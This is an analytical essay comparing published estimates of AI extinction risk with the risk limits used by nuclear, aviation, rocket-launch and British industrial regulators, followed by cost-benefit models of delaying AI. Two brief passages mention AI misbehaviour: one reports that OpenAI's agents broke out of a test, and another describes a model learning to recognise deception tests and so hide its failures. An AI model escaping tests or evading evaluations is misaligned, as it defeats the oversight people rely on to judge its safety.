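Nobody can confirm from experience that American plants meet the guideline for core damage. They have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one large core melt, at Three Mile Island. At exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect half an accident, so neither one nor zero would be surprising. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If we count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011, they have had five severe accidents, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That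 is two and a half times the American guideline. Those reactors had very different designs and regulators, however, so a worldwide average is weak evidence about any particular plant.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known figure in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. It comes from work on Concorde in the 1960s, and FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a 2024 guidance document from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how British officials derived it:

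1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's own systems caused 10 per cent of these, or one accident per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probability of every possible fault was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

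In figures, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all control over its tail, that one or more faults can produce. The FAA calls it catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less serious conditions are allowed to occur more often, with a limit of about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which might make the crew's work much harder.

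The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic condition separately. On a ten-hour flight, a single condition at the limit has a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring. A hundred of them together have a chance of about 1 in a million, which excludes pilot error and the other causes in the 90 per cent that the British officials set aside. The derivation also assumed that an aircraft has a hundred such conditions. One with 300 could meet the limit for each and be three times as dangerous as the derivation intended.

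The overall risk of flying is therefore much higher than one in a billion per hour. The airlines' association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. If flights last two hours on average, that is roughly one per 12 million hours. This is about 80 times the rate allowed for a single failure condition, and about a twelfth of the accident rate that the Concorde officials started from. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft built to them and to its other design rules have proved acceptably safe.

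No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers estimate such low failure rates by combining the rates for parts they can test. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The calculation is badly wrong if one fire can destroy both systems, so manufacturers must look for shared causes of failure.

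The FAA does not rely on probability estimates alone either. With rare exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough. When a system is too new for good data, the manufacturer has to leave a larger margin in the design or the analysis, or show that its conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. Europe's aviation agency plans to extend the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

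### Rocket launches

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, but there it limits the risk of each launch. The chance that a launch kills or seriously injures any particular member of the public must be at most 1 in a million. The expected number of such casualties among the public as a whole must be at most 0.0001.

The second limit is on an expected number, which combines the probability of harm with its size, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person just meets it, as does a 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 people. The FAA has a further rule for failures that could hurt many people at once, and companies often satisfy it with equipment that can destroy the rocket in flight.

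The limits apply to each launch separately, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. A company that launched 100 rockets a year, each exactly at the limit, would on average kill or seriously injure one member of the public per century. If it launched 1,000 a year, which would also be legal, the average would be one per decade.

### How regulators enforce the limits

Companies can rarely prove that a risk is as low as one in a million, and regulators rarely try to enforce such a limit directly. Instead, they enforce rules that they expect to produce the desired level of safety. For example, an American power reactor needs an operating licence, which sets limits and conditions on equipment, operating procedures, testing and maintenance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of its rules. Inspectors work at each plant, and the Commission can shut a reactor down.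 In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, without needing to calculate how much this had raised the probability of core damage.

The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. In 1990 the Commission decided that estimates of accident risk were too uncertain for the numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements. But the goals affect what the NRC may demand of existing plants. If a plant already has adequate protection, the NRC can normally order an improvement only if it would make the public substantially safer and justify its cost. Cutting the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 clearly counts as substantial.

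Guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) likewise describes its targets for accidents as reference levels, not legal limits. A plant's operator need not use them, but ONR's assessors should check the plant against them or an equivalent. British law does require companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a company can break the law by refusing a cheap safety measure even if its estimated risk is well within every target.

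American nuclear regulation is moving away from that kind of open-ended duty. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation doses below fixed legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a standard similar to ALARP. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, about as much as ten chest X-rays.

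The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard, and the industry expects doses to stay far below the limits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases. This could happen because a plant that exposes its neighbours to 10 millirem a year, and could cheaply reduce this to 2, must do so under ALARA but not under the limit alone.

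Reactor developers have also gained more say over how to demonstrate safety. In March 2026 the NRC approved a voluntary new route to a licence, known as Part 53. Applicants who choose it propose their own measures of overall risk and targets for them, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an article by the law firm K&L Gates. The NRC still has to accept these proposals, but a plant does not have to show continuously that it meets its targets.

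Aviation regulators enforce their standards mainly through certification. Before an airline can put a new type of aircraft into service, the manufacturer lists the ways the aircraft's systems could fail, classifies each failure by severity, and shows by analysis and testing that the dangerous ones are rare enough. The FAA checks this work, though it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. After certification, the FAA can order repairs or ground the aircraft. Separate investigators examine accidents and may find that the original analysis was wrong.

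The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the process can fail. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Its engineers expected pilots to correct an unintended activation quickly, so they classified it as "major" in normal flight, which meant the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lost control.

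An internal FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The strict limit for catastrophic failures had not been applied to this failure because Boeing had put it in the wrong category.

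### Compton's three in a million

These regulators set their limits for accidents that leave most of the world unharmed. The physicist Arthur Compton, who led one of the main laboratories in the project to build the first atomic bomb, reportedly chose the best-known limit on the risk of human extinction himself. During the Second World War, some of the project's scientists worried that the bomb's heat might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. In the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a later conversation with Compton, he said he would have stopped if the chance had proved to be more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

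AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports both Buck's account and a denial from Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". Compton lived three years after Buck's article appeared and never disputed it. So Compton may well have named the limit, even if Bethe was right that nobody had calculated a probability to compare with it.

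If the physics did rule out ignition, the remaining danger was that the physicists had made a mistake. It is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of that as low as three in a million. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

Compton's limit applied to a single decision, unlike HSE's yearly limits. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton weighed this risk against the possibility that Germany would build the bomb first, and he told Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than ending humanity. The public knew nothing about the risk until long after the test.

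Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and physicists used this to estimate how large the danger could be. One group's upper bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on its assumptions. Another group used the frequency of exploding stars to calculate a bound of 2 in 100 million, which it called "safe and stringent".

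The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even the second group's figure implied up to 120 expected deaths over ten years. He argued that no authority would have approved the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public through radiation. Starting from accepted limits on radiation risk, he proposed capping the yearly chance of extinction at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), or one in ten billion trillion (10⁻²²) if future generations count too. With ten billion people alive, the first limit allows one expected death every 100,000 years. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to agree on such limits well in advance, but no regulator has adopted his figures.

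Biologists in the 1970s had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared they might create a dangerous new pathogen, but they could not estimate how likely this was. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to suspend some kinds of experiment, and they did. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the work resume under strict guidelines but ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, then gradually relaxed them as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data.

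## Do low single-digit estimates exceed those limits, and is the comparison fair?

Estimates of 1 and 3 per cent by 2100 imply a yearly risk of death above the most that HSE, the British safety regulator, tolerates for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies a yearly risk of about half that limit if the danger is the same every year, but that is still nearly fifty times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. All three figures look far worse against limits on accidents that kill many people at once, but nobody designed those limits for extinction.

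### What the objectors say

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him as saying that this would be in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. According to a newspaper column by Koch, Russell reasons that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear, and that they might accept a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of extinction. But some chief executives of AI companies put the risk near one in ten, which is ten million times the level Russell thinks people might accept.

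That factor is too large, because it comes from dividing a total risk by a yearly limit. If the executives' one in ten covers a decade, the yearly risk is about one in a hundred and the gap is a factor of a million. Russell's limit is also a hundred times stricter than the American and Canadian figures for a large release of radioactive material, so reactors do not have to meet it. He may be right that extinction deserves a stricter limit than a meltdown.

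In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares AI with industry in more detail. Well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a given hazard kills one person, which is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. They demand much more safety where an accident could poison a nearby city, and they do not start an operation unless they can show it is safe enough. The engineer takes a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once. The engineer also admits to comparing the total risk of a whole field with the yearly risk of single projects, and to leaving out AI's benefits.

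*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most absolute version of the objection. It argues that if people accept a small risk of extinction once, they will have the same reasons to accept another, and eventually one of these gambles will go wrong. At 1 per cent per century, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries. But this assumes that the risk stays the same. If it halved every century after the first, the total would never reach 2 per cent. One commenter replied that AI developers expect something like this, because they hope that a safe superintelligence would prevent later disasters. The post itself makes an exception for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction.

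### The estimates as yearly rates

Most of these arguments start from 5 or 10 per cent, so they do not show whether *low* estimates break the limits. The forecasting tournament asked in 2022 about extinction by 2100, which was 78 years away. If the danger is the same every year, a probability P over the whole period corresponds to a yearly rate r, where

(1 − r)⁷⁸ = 1 − P.

For small probabilities, r is very close to P divided by 78.

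| Probability of extinction by 2100 | Yearly rate | Compared with HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | about 5 in 100,000 | half the limit |
| 1% | about 1.3 in 10,000 | 1.3 times the limit |
| 3% (AI experts' median) | about 4 in 10,000 | 4 times the limit |

Extinction kills everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. A disaster that killed a third of humanity would add a third of its probability to the average person's risk. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would add nothing, however bad it was, because these limits cover only deaths.

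The superforecasters' median falls in the band that HSE calls tolerable, but for a risk to be tolerable, HSE also expects somebody to have assessed it properly, reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, and reviewed it regularly. A chemical company that gave an inspector only a forecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent would not have shown that it had done any of these things.

Spreading the danger evenly may also understate the risk in the most dangerous years. Freitas Groff (2023) points out that yearly rates suit some risks, such as an asteroid strike, while others come from a single event, such as the creation of a particular technology. Suppose a superforecaster thinks that nearly all the danger will come in the five years after the first superintelligence. Her 0.38 per cent is then about 1 in 1,300 for each of those years, more than seven times the public limit. Her estimate would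 exceed the limit if the danger were confined to any period shorter than 38 years. A regulator would be unlikely to let a company average the dangerous years with the safer ones. HSE, for example, requires a guard on a dangerous machine however briefly anyone uses the machine.

### Killing everyone at once

If HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year, falls in proportion as the number of deaths N rises, it becomes

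(1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

With 8.2 billion people alive, the limit for an event that kills everyone is about one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) a year. The superforecasters' median is about 40 million times higher, and an estimate of 3 per cent is more than 300 million times higher. To meet the limit, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be about one in ten billion or less, and no published low estimate is close to that.

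This calculation takes a limit that ministers set for one industrial area in the Thames estuary and extends it to an event that kills 164 million times as many people. Regulators disagree even about much smaller accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

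Regulators also differ over how quickly the permitted chance of an accident should fall as the death toll rises. Dutch nuclear regulators divide it by a hundred, rather than ten, for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending their rule to everyone alive gives a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year, some 80 billion times stricter than the extended British limit. The history of industrial accidents gives us no basis for choosing between these rules for extinction. Unlike those accidents, extinction would leave nobody to learn from it and prevent all later generations from living. That might justify an even stricter limit, but we can't use it to work out what the limit should be.

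AI can be compared more directly with other causes of extinction. The NRC wants a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death. For extinction, the existing risk includes asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from our species' 200,000 years of survival that natural causes are likely to have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending it in any given year. 0.1 per cent of that is about 1 in 87 million a year, close to the limit Russell wants. The superforecasters' median is over 4,000 times higher.

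One could object that the existing risk should include other dangers people have created. The philosopher Toby Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and nuclear war 1 in 1,000, according to a comment under the forum post *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*. Including both would loosen the limit to roughly 1 in 3 million a year, and 0.38 per cent would still exceed it more than a hundredfold. But it is odd to loosen the limit on one danger because another is large.

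### Judgements and calculations

Engineers calculate failure rates from tests of real parts, whereas the estimates of AI catastrophe are people's judgements, so someone could object that comparing them is unfair.

The contrast is real but not complete, because engineers also use judgment when they choose which past accidents to count and which model to fit. HSE warns that a risk figure used alone can mislead, and the NRC considered its own estimates too uncertain to use as licensing requirements.

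More importantly, HSE's policy is to regulate more strictly when nobody can calculate the risk. Officials apply the precautionary principle when they have good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. They then construct a credible scenario and regulate as if it were true. For example, if scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer but can't prove it, HSE may treat it as a carcinogen.

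The dispute is about the first condition. HSE accepts as a good reason either similarity to activities known to be dangerous or a sound theory of how the harm would happen, reviewed by other experts if necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that extinction from AI has neither. On the other side, the United States, Britain and the European Union all agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test. One such escape is weak evidence about extinction, but HSE asks only whether serious harm *might* occur, and a government that signed the declaration would find that hard to deny.

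When nobody can test rival theories, HSE relies on expert judgement and looks at how the experts were chosen and whether anyone has controlled for bias. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests using subjective probabilities when experts cannot agree on how likely a harm is. The lack of a calculation is therefore a good reason not to make precise claims, such as that AI exceeds a limit by a factor of 1.3, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

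### One plant or a whole technology

The ExxonMobil engineer conceded that safety limits usually apply to one plant, aircraft system or rocket launch, while the AI estimates cover every developer in the world. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors ran exactly at the American guideline, the chance of a damaged core somewhere would be over 4 per cent a year. Nuclear regulators evidently tolerate single-digit percentages for the industry as a whole, though for an event that usually kills few people or none.

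If five companies contribute equally to the risk from AI, an estimate of 3 per cent by 2100 comes to about 8 in 100,000 a year per company, which is under HSE's public limit. HSE's rules give some support to dividing the risk by company, because they treat everything that one company controls on one site as a single activity.

But regulators who divide a risk also tend to divide the amount they allow. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, for which the FAA once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. When it replaced them with one limit for all three, it set that limit at 100 in a million, about the sum of the old ones. By the same reasoning, five AI companies that endanger the same people should share one limit. Unlike a family living beside a chemical plant, those people can't move away from the combined risk.

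Dividing the risk also barely changes the result for mass deaths. If a regulator gave AI the combined allowance of 100,000 major industrial sites, the extended British limit would rise from about one in a trillion to about one in eight million, and the superforecasters' median would still be 400 times that limit.

### Unfamiliar ways to fail

Safety engineers know a good deal about how boilers burst and engines catch fire. An inspector can examine a particular valve and say what will happen if it sticks. She can't do this for "AI", which Benthall argues is too vague a term to name a hazard. Without a list of possible failures, nobody can add up their probabilities and compare the sum with a limit.

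This is a good objection to certifying AI by numbers, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to show that its system is safe. Some failures are also hard to notice. The ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes a flat tyre, which a driver notices at once, from a flat spare, which she discovers only when she needs it. AI developers sometimes place a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If they then train it until it passes, they may teach it to be honest, or they may teach it to recognise the test, which would hide the failure from them.

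HSE says it will consider a ban when nobody can find controls they trust to work. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, because it turns to vapour so easily that employers could hardly keep it away from their workers. But HSE describes such bans as rare, and this one came after doctors had seen bladder cancer in many dye workers. A regulator who banned superintelligence would act before there were any victims. A supporter of the ban would reply that regulators can't wait for victims when the risk is extinction.

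### Larger risks that people already live with

People live with some dangers that no safety regulator would approve. The world keeps thousands of nuclear weapons, even though some Metaculus forecasters give a high chance of nuclear war. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single space mission, and the ExxonMobil engineer estimates that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 per cent. If society tolerates these risks, perhaps it should not panic over a 1 per cent chance of AI catastrophe by 2100.

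Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, whereas most of the people AI might kill have never been asked. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but their existence doesn't show that people find the risk acceptable. No government can remove another country's missiles, and many governments have spent decades negotiating to reduce them. A Scientific American article that opposes shutting AI down also recommends having fewer nuclear weapons to make extinction less likely.

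It can also be reasonable to set a stricter limit for a new danger than for an existing one. HSE does this for new housing near chemical plants. It advises against a significant development if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the usual public limit. Its reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making an existing neighbourhood safer can be very expensive. Superintelligence has not been built yet either, and by this stricter standard even the superforecasters' median is about five times too high. The comparison is weakest on what would be lost, because a builder can usually find another site, while giving up superintelligence might mean giving up large benefits.

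### What strict limits cost

Critics of strict regulation often point to nuclear power. In 2012 the NRC authorised the construction of new American reactors for the first time since 1978. Meanwhile, power companies burned coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. If safety rules caused the delay, they may have led to more deaths than they prevented.

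It's unclear how much safety regulation delayed nuclear power. Detailed rules, and changes to them during construction, may well have made reactors more expensive. But interest rates were also high in the late 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, and the companies were cancelling reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt its numerical safety goals until 1986, so those goals cannot have caused the collapse in orders.

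HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can push officials to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and that banning one solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one. It also points out that electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year but saves many more by running lights, lifts and life-support machines.

Koessler and colleagues say that a regulator should consider such benefits when it sets the limit, and that a more useful technology may deserve a higher one. Once the limit is set, a company can't exceed it just because its product is useful. Someone who thinks AI's benefits are enormous can therefore argue that AI should have its own, higher limit. But that argument doesn't show that AI meets the limits other industries face, and anyone making it has to say how high the new limit should be.

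### Limits in one country

A country that grounds an unsafe aircraft protects its own passengers even if other countries let it fly. National AI rules may not offer the same protection, because a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all of them. Russell sees the same difficulty for companies. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the head of each leading company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take over and investors would replace them.

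How much a national limit helps depends on what other countries do. Suppose the total risk is 1 per cent by 2100 and companies in one country account for 0.6 percentage points of it. If that country eliminates its share and nothing else changes, 0.4 per cent remains. If foreign companies take over the customers those companies lose, and the risk from foreign companies doubles, the total is 0.8 per cent. If the foreign companies are much more careless than the ones they replace, the total could rise above 1 per cent.

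This is a serious argument against acting alone, but it doesn't address whether the risk is tolerable, and it supports an agreement between countries equally well. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that the fear of falling behind can weaken safety standards. In its account, governments never settled how much risk from AI the public should bear, and people promoting AI filled the gap with talk of an arms race. If each country justifies its risks by pointing to the others', all of them can end up accepting more risk than any of them wanted.

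### Limits proposed for AI

Governments and companies have mostly avoided saying how much risk from AI is too much. Instead, they rely on thresholds for computing power and capabilities, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Both kinds of threshold are easier to check than a probability of disaster. But nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is far too loose or far too strict without some idea of the risk it allows.

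Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore recommend setting limits on risk first and using them to choose capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and analysts estimate that ten groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. To stay within the limit, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000. Biologists work out which abilities would help that much, and the company tests for them. If the model has those abilities, the company must add safeguards that bring the risk within the limit before it releases the model.

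Such a limit would keep a company from first learning how large a risk is and then deciding that it is acceptable. It would also let a regulator treat hacking and biological risks consistently, and leave companies free to find cheaper safeguards. But a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the science of estimating these risks is poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators should set the limits, since the public would bear most of the harm.

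At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), their published frameworks define these thresholds mainly by capability. Meta's 2025 framework is closer to a limit on outcomes. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if the company cannot reduce the danger. The promise includes no probability, and it might lapse if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enabled the scenario.

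Other companies have the same problem when they measure "marginal risk", the amount a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different baselines. If each one compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, every release can add very little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Koessler and colleagues foresaw a worse version, in which each company includes in its baseline the models it expects competitors to release, and behaves recklessly because it assumes the others will.

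Recent AI rules also set no numerical limit. California's 2025 transparency law defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, which is nearly the size of accident used in HSE's limit. But the law describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material", whereas HSE gives a number. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define in advance which systemic risks they will accept, using criteria they choose themselves.

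The most developed recent proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), calls for common minimum thresholds for all companies. It derives the thresholds for hacking and biological weapons from the harm a model is expected to cause, and those for AI that automates AI research from the observed speed of AI progress. Speed is easier to measure, but the method therefore sets no limit on expected harm from the kind of self-improvement that Hubinger fears most.

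Individuals have been bolder, and they disagree widely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts puts this at about 160 million expected deaths. The forum commenter who repeated Ord's figures would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for each new version of GPT, though preferably with a pause after the next one. Without the pause, ten companies each releasing two such models a year would together create a yearly risk of 1 in 500, or about 14 per cent over 78 years. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to start by calculating the probability that they will lose control of their AI. He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would persuade governments to adopt common rules, according to *AI firms warned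 to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

### The version that survives

The claim that AI exceeds accepted limits millions of times over is unsound because it depends on either comparing a total risk with a yearly one or applying a limit for industrial accidents to the whole human race. The claim that no risk of extinction is ever acceptable also fails, since even its defenders make exceptions.

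A more modest version of the comparison holds. HSE would regard the risk as broadly acceptable only if the estimate were below about 0.008 per cent by 2100, even on the measure most favourable to AI, which is the risk to one person. Some superforecasters gave figures close to zero, which may be low enough. Their median is too high, as is any estimate of 1 or 3 per cent, even if one divides the risk among five companies. HSE would expect whoever creates a risk of that size to assess it, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable and show that the controls work. This duty also applies to someone who refuses to give an estimate, because HSE becomes more cautious when it can't calculate a risk.

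This defeats the premise that only a high risk justifies severe restrictions. Regulators of hazardous industries restrict companies at probabilities that most people would call tiny, and they treat this as ordinary regulation. These precedents don't justify a ban on superintelligence by themselves, because HSE considers bans for risks that nobody knows how to control, and people disagree about whether AI is one of them. For risks in the tolerable band, HSE applies ALARP, so what AI companies would have to do depends on what each precaution costs and how much danger it removes.

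## What does weighing costs against benefits recommend when the probability is low?

Under a fixed limit, the decision to act depends only on how large the risk is. Under cost-benefit analysis, it depends on how much a policy would change the risk and at what cost, so the two methods can disagree. A policy that barely reduces a risk may not be worth its cost even if the risk is far above the limit, while a very cheap precaution may be worth taking even if the risk is already below it.

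American agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits when they write safety rules, and they value preventing one death at around $10 million. Restricting AI might lead to more deaths as well as cost money, because advanced AI might cure diseases, so the simplest approach is to compare lives saved with lives lost.

### An illustration

Most of the figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next ten years. A proposed law would delay advanced AI by a year, and the extra safety work would reduce the chance to 0.9 per cent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that reduction would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. On these figures, the law would save a net 2.2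 million lives in expectation.

It would break even if it cut the risk by

6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

If the risk is only 0.01 per cent and the law again removes a tenth of it, the law saves 82,000 lives. The delay still causes 6 million deaths, so the law now fails the test. Even a law that removed the whole risk would save only 820,000 lives. If the risk starts below about 0.07 per cent, no law that causes this many deaths can pass.

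A law that removed a tenth of the risk would save more lives than its delay would lose at some of the low estimates people actually give, but not at others. At 3 per cent, it would save about 25 million lives. At 0.38 per cent, it would save 3.1 million, about half the number lost to the delay, and it would have to remove almost a fifth of the risk to break even. HSE often makes companies pay for precautions that cost more than they are worth, but that rule trades a company's money for other people's safety. Delay trades some people's lives for others', and it is hard to see why one set should count for more.

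The result depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. If it prevented all of them, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, and the law would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.73 percentage points to make up for them. If it prevented one in a hundred, a cut of 0.007 points would be enough. The calculation should include only benefits that depend on the restricted systems. A law against training more powerful general-purpose models need not delay a program that screens photographs for eye disease.

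Counting years of life rather than lives strengthens the case for the law, because most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the law would break even by reducing the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

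Economists have made more careful versions of this calculation, many of which build on the work of Charles Jones at Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a government that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. The government should keep going until

v(c) = g / δ,

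where v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption c, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and the government should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The government would run the AI for 40 years, make everyone 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a ceiling on the wellbeing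 that consumption can provide, and the government would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so the government should never switch the AI on.

Jones says he made up these yearly risks. Under his formula, the government would run the AI for about 27 years if the risk were 0.1 per cent a year and γ were 2, which brings the total risk to 2.6 per cent. A tenfold fall in the yearly risk reduces the total by only about a third, because the government would use the safer AI for much longer.

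A further model in the same paper fits one-off estimates better. The government either deploys AI permanently, with a single immediate chance of extinction, or never deploys it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
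| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Health benefits make such a difference because they save lives, and lives are also what extinction would take. Extra consumption makes much less difference. With γ at 3, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 1.9 to 2.6 per cent.

An estimate of 1 per cent is below every figure in the table, so by this model the government should go ahead. But the model compares only AI now with no AI ever. Accepting a 1 per cent risk could be better than giving up AI and still much worse than waiting two years for a 0.5 per cent risk, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety improves. His model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, a judgement many people would reject.

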